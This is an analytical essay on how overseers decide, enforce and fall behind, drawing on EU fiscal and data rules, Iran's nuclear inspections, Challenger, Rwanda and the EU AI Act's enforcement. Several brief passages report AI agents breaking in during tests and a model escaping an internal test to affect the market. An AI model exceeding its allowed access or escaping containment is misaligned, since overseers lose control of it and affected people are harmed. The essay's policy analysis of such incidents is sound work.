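Suppose an AI system that may be out of control would do 10 units of harm a day if it were, and suspending it would do 2 units a day either way. One such alarm in three is real, and governments need 14 days to agree on what to do. Letting the system run during that time does about 47 units of harm on average, while suspending it does 28. Suspending it first is better whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 20%, and the threshold is lower if the harm grows from day to day. Under a unanimity rule, however, the system keeps running until the last government agrees to suspend it, and the government most likely to hesitate is the one whose company built it.

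Governments have accepted a faster procedure for disease outbreaks. The director-general of the World Health Organization can declare an international emergency without a vote by member states, after consulting a committee of experts. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox, although the experts opposed it by nine to six. But a declaration only allows the director-general to make recommendations, which governments can ignore. They would be much more reluctant to let one official shut down an AI system that their companies or armed forces relied on.

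## Enforcement against powerful states and firms

After reaching a decision, an overseer still has to make defying it worse than complying. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). People who weigh gains against losses will obey a rule when the probability of a sanction times its size exceeds what they would gain by breaking the rule. If the factory on the river saves 30 by dumping its waste and the fine is 200, it will comply if its chance of paying the fine is above 15%.

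That chance depends on several people doing their jobs. Suppose inspectors catch half of all dumping, courts uphold 80% of the cases, and the river authority's board is willing to impose the fine in only a quarter of the upheld cases. The factory then pays 10% of the time. Its expected fine is 20, so it dumps. To deter it, the authority would have to catch more than 75% of dumping, or the board would have to impose the fine in more than 37.5% of upheld cases. The second change needs no extra inspectors, but the board must be willing to upset the factory.

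Becker pointed out that raising a fine is usually cheaper than catching more offenders. In the inspection game, heavier penalties can lead inspectors to relax. Even without that effect, raising the fine works only if the board is as willing to impose a large sanction as a small one, and large sanctions often hurt the enforcer too. Suppose the authority threatens to close the factory. Closure would cost the factory 1,000 and the towns 120 in lost wages and taxes, but would prevent only 50 of damage. The towns would lose by carrying out the threat, and the factory knows this. The threat is credible only if the towns have another reason to carry it out, such as maintaining their reputation among other polluters.

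Scholars still disagree about how much sanctions contribute to governments keeping their treaties, but sanctions should matter most when a rule requires a powerful party to give up something valuable.

### Europe's deficit rules

EU governments agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP, and countries that use the euro can be fined if they persistently exceed the limit. By 2003 France and Germany had both exceeded it, and the European Commission recommended moving them a step closer to fines. The decision was up to the member states' finance ministers, several of whom could expect to need leniency themselves one day, and they suspended the procedure instead. The EU's top court ruled in 2004 that the way they had done this was unlawful, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules.

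After the euro crisis, the EU tried to take the decision on penalties away from the ministers. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it within ten days. This made penalties nearly automatic once the Commission had proposed them, much like the reverse consensus that the World Trade Organization uses to adopt rulings.

The first real test came in 2016, when ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. Each country could have been fined up to 0.2% of its GDP, roughly €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. The Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the ministers accepted it. Both countries had been through a deep recession, and Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier, so the Commission had reason to fear a backlash. That same year its president,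 Jean-Claude Juncker, said it had given France leeway "because it is France".

Changing the voting rule had left the Commission, instead of the ministers, reluctant to impose fines. The fine was also badly designed, because fining a government that is short of money makes its deficit larger. The EU did fine Spain €19 million in 2015 because one of its regions had misreported its deficit. That fine was small, hardly anyone thought it would damage the economy, and the offence was easy to prove.

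By 2024, no country had paid a fine for its deficit. A reform that year cut the fines to at most 0.05% of GDP every six months, in the hope that the EU would be more willing to impose them. Even without fines, the rules had some effect. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), by Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the International Monetary Fund, found that the limit had drawn deficits toward 3% of GDP and made very large ones less common. Governments may have cared about the embarrassment, or about what lenders would think, even when they didn't expect to be fined.

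### Data protection and Ireland

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, independent regulators, not governments, can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. When a case crosses borders, the regulator in the country where the company has its European headquarters takes the lead. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland, which has about five million people.

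So hundreds of millions of Europeans depended largely on the regulator in Ireland, a small country that relied on the companies for tax revenue. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council estimated that three corporate groups paid about a third of Ireland's corporation tax between 2017 and 2021.

Regulators elsewhere complained that Ireland was slow and lenient, and in some cases they overruled it. The Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for failing to tell users enough about their data. After the other regulators objected, the fine rose to €225 million in 2021. In a case about Meta sending Europeans' data to the United States, Ireland proposed no fine at all. The other regulators insisted on one, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023.

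It's hard to show that Ireland's economic interests caused the leniency. Its regulator was small when the law took effect, expected companies with excellent lawyers to challenge every decision, and had to consult its counterparts across Europe. The regulator has since become one of the toughest by total fines. RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), an article hostile to the fines, lists two Irish penalties against TikTok alone, of €345 million in 2023 and €530 million in 2025.

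Delay weakens even a large fine. The activist Max Schrems first complained about Meta's data transfers in 2013, ten years before the fine. Two cases at the EU's top court took up part of that time, and the GDPR did not apply until 2018. But for a company that can earn 10% a year on its money, a €1.2 billion fine due in ten years costs only about €460 million today. Appeals can postpone payment further.

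In 2025 the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations. Some of its newer laws had already made the Commission, rather than the company's host country, the main enforcer for the largest online platforms and the developers of general-purpose AI models. Enforcement against these companies no longer depends on Ireland, but anyone who wants to stop a fine now has one obvious institution to pressure.

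### Iran since 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found that Iran had broken its obligations to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA had not asked for the attacks, and Israel had prepared them well before the vote. But Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with it.

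The inspectors had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. If Iran enriched that stock to the roughly 90% needed for a bomb, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual yardstick. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what happened to it.

UN sanctions on Iran returned next, in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal. Any of the deal's main parties could trigger it, and earlier sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise it, which made the sanctions much less effective. Iran later abandoned an arrangement it had reached with the IAEA in Cairo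 to renew inspections.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said he expected inspectors to return under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). They got into only one site, the Bushehr power plant, in September. Iran's position, according to state media, was that nobody could expect normal inspections of a country under continuous attack (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026).

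The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years. In October Grossi asked the Council for immediate access. In November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, and it suggested small technical steps that might let inspectors back in. Arab News reports no agreement on these steps.

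Becker's condition needs an amendment to cover this case, because a sanction deters only to the extent that breaking the rule makes it more likely. Suppose a government thinks it has a 60% chance of being attacked if it hides its uranium and a 50% chance if it lets inspectors in. Cooperation then lowers the risk by only ten percentage points, however terrible an attack would be. If the government also believes that inspectors' findings help the attackers choose targets, cooperation may look more dangerous than secrecy.

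Supporters of the strikes can reply that the bombs damaged enrichment plants that were still standing after years of inspections. This may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but the attacks also ended most of the inspections that would have shown how long the delay was.

### What a fine means to an AI developer

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. If a violation carried a 10% chance of the full fine, the expected cost would be $60 million, or roughly one day's turnover.

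The developer would have earned most of its revenue without breaking the rules, so the fine should be compared with the extra profit from the violation, such as the money it saved by skipping tests or earned by releasing a model sooner. Comparing the fine with revenue makes it look trivial.

Suppose a proper safety assessment would delay a new model by a month, and the delay would cost the developer 10% of that month's revenue, or about $167 million. If half of that revenue would have gone on computing power and other costs, skipping the assessment would gain the developer about $83 million. This is more than the expected fine if the chance of the full fine is 10%, but less if it is 15%. The table shows how likely the full fine would have to be to offset different gains.

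| Gain from the violation | Chance of the full fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| $20 million | More than 3.3% |
| $83 million | More than 14% |
| $300 million | More than 50% |
| $600 million or more | No chance is high enough |

The fine can therefore deter a developer from skimping on paperwork or tests, even if a fine is fairly unlikely, but it can't deter one that expects to gain billions by winning a race. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add to the cost of being caught, though it is hard to predict by how much.

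The ceiling is also based on the previous financial year's turnover, so a developer whose turnover has since tripled could be fined at most 1% of its current turnover. The Act sets a higher ceiling, 7% of turnover or €35 million, for practices it bans. Since 2 December these have included AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A developer that neglects the risk of losing control of its model therefore faces a lower maximum fine, relative to its size, than one that sells such a system.

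Exclusion from the market is a much stronger threat. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* describes the Commission's power to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer in this example earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a complete ban would cost it $4 billion in revenue a year until it complied. But every European hospital, bank and software firm that used its models would lose access to them. AP reported in July that the EU already regards its heavy reliance on American software companies as a weakness. The Commission would probably accept that disruption to stop an imminent catastrophe, but not to punish a late report.

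### The first four months

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Reports differ slightly on how many people work in the unit that evaluates advanced models. Stan (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026) counts 36, and tportal, citing Politico, counts 37. A Commission official told Soares (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026) that the number was 38 and that another 34 people worked on regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole office.

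These figures probably describe the same unit on slightly different dates. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives a combined total of 71 people for the two units, which matches 34 plus 37. The 38 additional staff that AP reported seem to be posts the Commission has proposed for 2027, which depend on the EU's budget.

Whichever figure is right, the team is small for the work. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says the job will probably take more than 150 people and that EU salaries can't compete with those at AI companies. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, according to tportal. A small team can still be effective if it concentrates on the few developers with the most capable models, an approach Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI recommended to Soares. She also thought the first three to six months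 would set the tone for years.

The office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The office sent some to leading developers, with questions about safety, and others to more than 30 companies that had not published the summaries of training data the Act requires. It then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. If a company's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself and can go on to order changes and impose fines.

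The Commission had not gone that far by early December, when Bloomberg reported that a decision on formal proceedings might slip to January. It had announced no fine or order against any developer under the rules for advanced models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Campaigners have asked the Commission to use every available step, up to fines and removal from the market.

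Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Commission is timid. It took about 13 months to fine Apple and Meta after it began investigating them in March 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition among large platforms. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers internal tests is a bigger obstacle to enforcement. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official argued that the Act can cover such a test when the model escapes it and affects the EU market. A developer that expects a court to reject that argument will think a fine is less likely.

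### Pressure from Washington

In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that he announced a trade investigation, which can lead to tariffs. He also promised tariffs, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026). The investigation may not have formally begun by late November, when Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to open it.

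If the United States retaliated with tariffs, a fine would cost the EU far more than the expense of collecting it. Suppose the Commission fines an AI developer €500 million and the United States responds with tariffs that cost European exporters €5 billion. The fine would make sense only if it prevented a great deal of harm, and the exporters, who have nothing to do with AI, would lobby against it. Even a 10% chance of such tariffs would create an expected loss equal to the fine. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

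The pressure has not stopped the EU from fining American companies. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, at the height of an earlier dispute over tariffs, and then fined Google more than both combined. But the pressure may have reduced the fines. The law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and Google's fine was about 0.3% of its parent company's 2024 turnover of $350 billion. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate in any case, so the low figure doesn't prove that Trump's threats worked.

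Other disputes make it harder to judge what the threats achieve. In November the State Department also opposed an EU-wide levy on digital companies (LB.ua, *Трамп застеріг ЄС від запровадження загальноєвропейського податку для технологічних гігантів*, 2026). That same week the American government proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including the EU, for reasons unrelated to AI. If European exporters expect tariffs whatever the Commission does, the threat gives the Commission less reason to go easy on AI developers. The amendment to Becker's condition applies to Washington's sanctions as well as to Europe's.

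### Stopping a company the state depends on

Governments have struggled to prosecute large banks. In 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. The US Justice Department let it pay $1.9 billion instead of prosecuting it. If convicted, the bank might have lost its American licence, and the conviction might have alarmed investors. The attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute because of the possible economic effects.

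American prosecutors also remembered the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which they had charged in 2002 over its work for the energy company Enron. The firm collapsed, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

But dependence on large banks didn't make prosecuting them impossible. In 2014 Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. Prosecutors had first checked with regulators that the banks could keep operating, so they could punish the banks without cutting off their customers.

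A government that relies on an AI developer is in a similar position. If its ministries, armed forces and largest companies all run on one developer's models, it can't credibly threaten to shut the developer down overnight. The threat is more believable if users can switch to a competitor or keep an older model running, or if the action would mostly hurt other people. According to Dagens PS, the United States used export restrictions to stop Anthropic's Mythos model because of worries about its ability to carry out cyber attacks. Export restrictions mainly deprive foreign customers, so they harm the American government less than a ban at home would.

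For the same reason, stopping a new model is easier than withdrawing one that people already use. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its customers kept the models they had. A government that ordered such a delay would hurt the developer's prospects, but no hospital would lose a tool it relied on. Europeans depend on a model least before its release. The Commission can question developers then, but the AI Act generally exempts pre-release testing.

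## How overseers lose sight of their purpose and fall behind events

An overseer can also fail when nobody is deceiving, lobbying or threatening it. Suppose the river authority's manual requires 400 water samples a year. The samples are meant to find pollution, but managers promote inspectors who meet the quota, because samples are much easier to count than prevented harm. The inspectors then take most of their samples from the nearest footbridge, so the authority learns little about the river even though it meets its target every year.

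In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore trace such failures to the features that make bureaucracies useful. General rules make bureaucracies predictable, and dividing work among specialists makes them competent. Barnett and Finnemore judge an organisation by its publicly stated mission, and describe five ways these features can lead officials to undermine it.

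### Five ways to undermine a mission

Officials can come to follow rules and procedures for their own sake. UN missions in countries recovering from war organise elections as a step toward stable government. But officials began to treat holding an election as proof that a mission had succeeded, and sometimes held one when the evidence suggested it was too early. In Bosnia, according to Barnett and Finnemore, elections ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent.

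A general rule can also fit a particular case poorly. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the International Monetary Fund prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, roughly as it had in Latin America. But the Asian governments had not been overspending, and the fund later admitted that its advice had made matters worse.

Exceptions can gradually become normal. Before 1980 the UN's refugee agency insisted that refugees' return home be safe and voluntary. It then began to weigh this principle against other aims, such as helping a peace process, and involuntary returns became more common. Each step was small, and staff who arrived later may not have known that the practice had once been considered unacceptable. Barnett and Finnemore offer this only as a possible example, because they knew of no study of the process in an international organisation.

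Some officials get too little outside feedback to notice that they are failing. The anthropologist James Ferguson compared the World Bank's description of Lesotho with what historians and geographers knew about the country. The bank had described a place with exactly the problems it knew how to solve, and its projects there had a poor record.

Departments can also develop rival ideas of what the organisation is for. In Bosnia in the early 1990s, some UN officials put neutrality first, because they thought the UN's authority depended on it. Others prioritised feeding and protecting civilians, which sometimes meant opposing the side that was attacking them. The UN adopted a series of contradictory policies that protected civilians poorly.

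Any bureaucracy is somewhat prone to rigid procedures, misapplied rules and creeping exceptions. Barnett and Finnemore name three conditions that make these problems worse and can also cause insulation and internal conflict. A vague mission lets each department define success for itself. With weak feedback, poor work has few consequences for the organisation. Staff who come mostly from one profession tend to notice and overlook the same things. The smallpox campaign had a precise goal and quick feedback, which may partly explain why its staff revised their methods so well. An overseer of AI developers would probably have neither, because people disagree about what counts as safe and the worst accidents it is supposed to prevent have never happened.

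The theory is easier to illustrate than to test. It has five mechanisms and three conditions, so almost any failure will fit some part of it after the fact, and Barnett and Finnemore accept that they can identify only tendencies. They also chose their examples to show the mechanisms at work, so we can't use those examples to judge how often bureaucratic culture causes failures.

### The Challenger launch

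Barnett and Finnemore took the idea that exceptions become normal from Diane Vaughan's 1996 study, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. NASA oversaw Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each joint in the boosters was sealed by two rubber O-rings, with the second as a backup. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but after some flights engineers found that it had eroded them.

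Each time, the engineers investigated and found an explanation, and the next shuttle came home safely. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that because the second ring had always held, NASA waived its requirements for the rings instead of halting the programme to redesign the joint. In it, Vaughan says the people involved "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". On 28 January 1986, Challenger took off on an unusually cold morning. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

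The 24 earlier shuttle flights had all returned safely, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if the risk of disaster had been 1 in 25 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38% (0.96^24).

The record of past flights also showed that ring damage was more common in the cold, but nobody had spotted the pattern. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that it was too cold to fly. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. They had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, which was part of the problem. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all 24 flights and found damage on three of the 20 with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all four of the colder ones.

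Before Vaughan's book, the usual explanation was groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. Her account is more worrying for an overseer because, as Astronomy magazine points out, NASA's staff had followed every prescribed procedure. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol engineer who refused to approve the launch, instead blamed pressure from NASA managers that night. Both explanations could be right, since years of accepting damage would have made it easier for managers to dismiss one more warning.

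### The UN and Rwanda

In Rwanda, UN officials misjudged events and governments refused to help. In about 100 days from April 1994, Hutu extremists and their followers killed roughly 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The UN already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country to help carry out a peace agreement. An independent inquiry reported to the UN in December 1999 that a force of that size should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres.

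On 11 January 1994 the force's commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York about an informant in a Hutu militia. The informant had orders to register all the Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. He also said the militia planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw.

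Dallaire planned to act within 36 hours, first raiding a store of at least 135 weapons. Officials in New York forbade the raid because they thought it exceeded the force's mandate. They told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president, whose party ran the militia. The party's leader then reportedly ordered his people to hand out weapons faster.

The table separates the main failures that the inquiry described.

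| Period | UN officials | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, 1993 | Overlooked a UN report that raised the possibility of genocide; requested about 2,500 troops when the team sent to Rwanda had estimated 4,500 | The United States suggested 100 troops and France thought 1,000 enough; the Security Council weakened the mandate on collecting weapons |
| Warnings, January to March 1994 | Forbade raids on arms stores; did not tell the Council about the cable | Kept pressing the mission to save money |
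| First weeks of killing, April | Concentrated on restoring a ceasefire | Belgium withdrew after ten of its soldiers were killed, and lobbied for the whole force to leave; the Council cut the force to about 270 |
| May to July | Gave the Council a vaguer plan than the mission had drafted | Authorised 5,500 troops on 17 May, but had provided only 550 by 25 July |

The inquiry blamed officials for not telling the Council about the cable and for not keeping up the pressure on the president. It did not blame them for how they read the mandate, since the Council had deliberately limited the force's role in collecting weapons. It's hard to know how much difference either step would have made. The American, French and Belgian ambassadors in Kigali learned of the informant's claims within days, and the United States and France could veto anything the Council proposed. But smaller members such as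 Nigeria, which later argued for a stronger force, might have done so sooner.

Some of the officials' mistakes were responses to governments. For example, they reduced Dallaire's troop request before the Council saw it because they expected a refusal. The inquiry thought they were probably right to expect one.

Other mistakes fit Barnett and Finnemore's account better. Officials kept applying the usual peacekeeping formula of staying neutral and negotiating a ceasefire, even though the extermination of civilians was separate from the war between the two armies. They also threatened to withdraw the force if Rwanda's politicians made no progress, although the cable had warned that extremists wanted the peacekeepers to leave.

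The governments' refusals probably did more harm. By 21 April they knew about the killings and still voted unanimously to cut the force. Better officials could have warned them earlier and more clearly, but those officials would still have had no soldiers of their own to send.

### Would tighter control help?

The political scientist Ranjit Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), found evidence that governments get worse results when they control international officials more closely. This casts some doubt on the idea that the officials' culture is the main problem. Lall studied 53 international bodies, mostly concerned with development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. He measured their performance using assessments by the governments of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. Most of these assessments covered whether a body achieved its aims,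 spent money well and responded to the people affected by its work.

Lall gave each body up to one point on each of six measures of its independence in practice:

- whether its staff propose policies
- whether they draft the budget
- whether they prepare the governing body's agenda
- whether members decide by majority instead of unanimity
- how much of its funding comes from donors other than governments
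- how much of its income it earns itself

He took the first four from a survey of the bodies' heads and the last two from financial accounts. He then scored each body's formal independence on the same six measures, using its treaty and rules.

Each extra point of practical independence was associated with a performance score about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The link was clear in every government's ratings except Denmark's, which covered only 17 of the bodies. Independence on paper made no detectable difference to performance and was a poor guide to independence in practice.

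One of his examples is the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), whose constitution lets its director-general propose policies and its members settle most matters by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates write the proposals, and members almost always decide by consensus. Food-exporting countries, especially the United States, blocked plans for a global food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. The World Food Programme has a similar purpose, membership and number of staff, but it had the eighth-highest rating of 50 bodies, while the FAO had the fifth-lowest.

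Good performance might also lead to independence, if governments interfere less with bodies that succeed. Governments find it harder to meddle in technical work, so Lall checked for this by looking only at the part of a body's independence that he could predict from how technical its work was. That part was still linked to performance, but the method is valid only if technical work doesn't improve performance in some other way, which nobody can verify.

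We should also be careful about applying his results to overseers, because most of the bodies in his sample deliver aid or lend money. A government might give a low rating to an inspectorate that had just embarrassed it.

Lall presents his argument as a challenge to Barnett and Finnemore, but both could be right. His results are averages, so some independent bodies may still drift from their missions. A body can also be independent of governments while facing outside review, which insulated officials lack.

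### Why rules arrive late

Even officials who keep their purpose in mind can act too late. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace-safety agency had taken an average of more than seven years to issue each major standard since 1981, with times ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The agency has to show that industry can feasibly meet each standard and be ready to defend its evidence in court. These steps prevent some bad rules, but workers go without protection in the meantime. International rules that need consensus can take even longer.

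Rules can also be out of date by the time they take effect. In 1999, banking regulators from the main economies proposed new rules on how much capital banks must hold, and in 2004 they agreed on a version called Basel II. It let banks hold little capital against securities with top credit ratings. Many European banks began using it in 2007 and 2008, as those ratings were proving unreliable.

### Reform after disasters

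A crisis sometimes speeds up reform. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for more than two days, and by then a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties, one requiring countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders and one on emergency assistance.

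They could move so quickly partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. Reporting an accident is also a fairly light burden for a government. A treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves was more demanding and took until 1994. It relies on governments reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties.

The financial crisis of 2008 led to stronger banking rules, but slowly. Regulators agreed on Basel III in 2010, and large banks now hold considerably more capital. But regulators didn't settle the last part of the package until 2017. They then postponed its start from 2022 to 2023, and the EU, Britain and the United States all missed the new date.

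Meanwhile, the political pressure faded. In 2018 the US Congress loosened the rules for many banks with less than $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, one of those banks, collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the looser approach had made supervision less effective.

After other disasters, people learned little or drew the wrong lesson. In 1993 Somali militias killed Pakistani and American peacekeepers. The researcher Jarat Chopra, cited by Barnett and Finnemore, observed that the UN had arranged its conferences on the lessons of Somalia so that nothing damaging to its record could come out. Governments concluded that they should avoid risky missions. In April 1994 Britain cited Somalia in the Security Council as a reason not to reinforce the peacekeepers in Rwanda.

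The genocide in Rwanda did not quickly make UN protection more reliable. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area. The Security Council did not meet specifically to discuss the Rwanda inquiry's report until April 2000, four months after its publication, according to a United Nations press release (2000).

Reformers may also prepare too narrowly for a repeat of the last disaster. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States moved its disaster-relief agency into a new department that concentrated on terrorism, and the agency handled Hurricane Katrina badly in 2005. Poor leadership was also to blame. NASA set up a new safety office after the Challenger accident, but for years it treated damage from loose foam as routine, and in 2003 such damage led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Vaughan saw similar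 decision-making behind both accidents.

These are famous cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often crises lead to good institutions. But the quickest reforms after Chernobyl started from existing drafts and required little of powerful governments. When a reform required more of them, governments took years over it, weakened it later or never attempted it. Waiting for a crisis also makes no sense if the first one could be too severe to recover from.

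The AI break-ins of summer 2026 were small enough to learn from. Developers responded with voluntary promises, much as the chemical industry responded to the Bhopal disaster with its Responsible Care programme. But Bhopal also prompted Congress to pass a law in 1986 that produced emissions figures, which King and Lenox used to test Responsible Care.

### The EU's 16-month delay

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. The Act became law in 2024, and its duties were to start in stages.

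The EU's duties for a list of high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers and marking exams, were due to start on 2 August 2026. That July the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Companies had lobbied for more time, and the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late. The delay did not affect the separate duties on developers of frontier models.

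AI could change a great deal in 16 months. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, it would grow 16-fold in 16 months. A horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, would become 256 hours, or 32 working days. If the doubling time were seven months, the horizon would grow only about fivefold.

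A horizon 16 times longer doesn't make a model 16 times as useful or dangerous. Suppose a model has the same chance of ruining a task in every hour of work. That chance is about 4.2% an hour for a model with a 16-hour horizon and about 0.27% for one with a 256-hour horizon. The first would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes, and the second on tasks of up to 3.7 hours. A bank or hospital may care more about 99% reliability than about 50% reliability.

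METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with clear goals, so progress on messier work could be slower. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which makes it hard to check whether the trend has continued.

The time horizon hardly matters for many of the delayed duties. A program that ranks job applicants can discriminate against women even if it cannot work alone for a month. However fast AI improves, applicants will have to rely on existing discrimination and data protection law for another 16 months. Developers' duties to keep records and check their data for bias will make sense for more capable systems too.

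The duty to keep these systems under human oversight may work less well as they become more autonomous. A recruiter can review a program's rankings one vacancy at a time, but would find it much harder to supervise an agent that ran a company's hiring for weeks. Employers can adopt such agents before the duty starts. The Act exempts most systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly, so the delay will leave more systems outside the rules.

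## Overseers with too much power

An overseer strong and fast enough to stop anyone can itself be dangerous. Suppose the river authority could close any factory overnight without giving a reason. Its head might close a factory to help a friend who owns a competitor, or close a harmless one by mistake and never find out. Anyone who wanted to dominate the five towns would also have good reason to seize control of the authority.

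Whether such an overseer is worth having depends partly on how bad the harm is that a weaker one would fail to prevent.

### Bostrom's case for a very strong overseer

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody can put one back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

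A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to build one. He thinks more than one person in a million might want to destroy a city regardless of the punishment. With eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000 potential bombers.

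His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The table shows the kinds of danger he has in mind.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
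| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Policing that stops every attempt in advance |
| A few powerful states gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | A global body that can restrain great powers |
| Millions of people each do a little damage | Much faster global warming | A global body that can make every state do its part |
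| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by everyone who has the technology |

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them inadequate. Stopping all research would be nearly impossible, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the danger from individuals by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. If the number could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the supply of attackers would prevent disaster in about 7.5% of cases.

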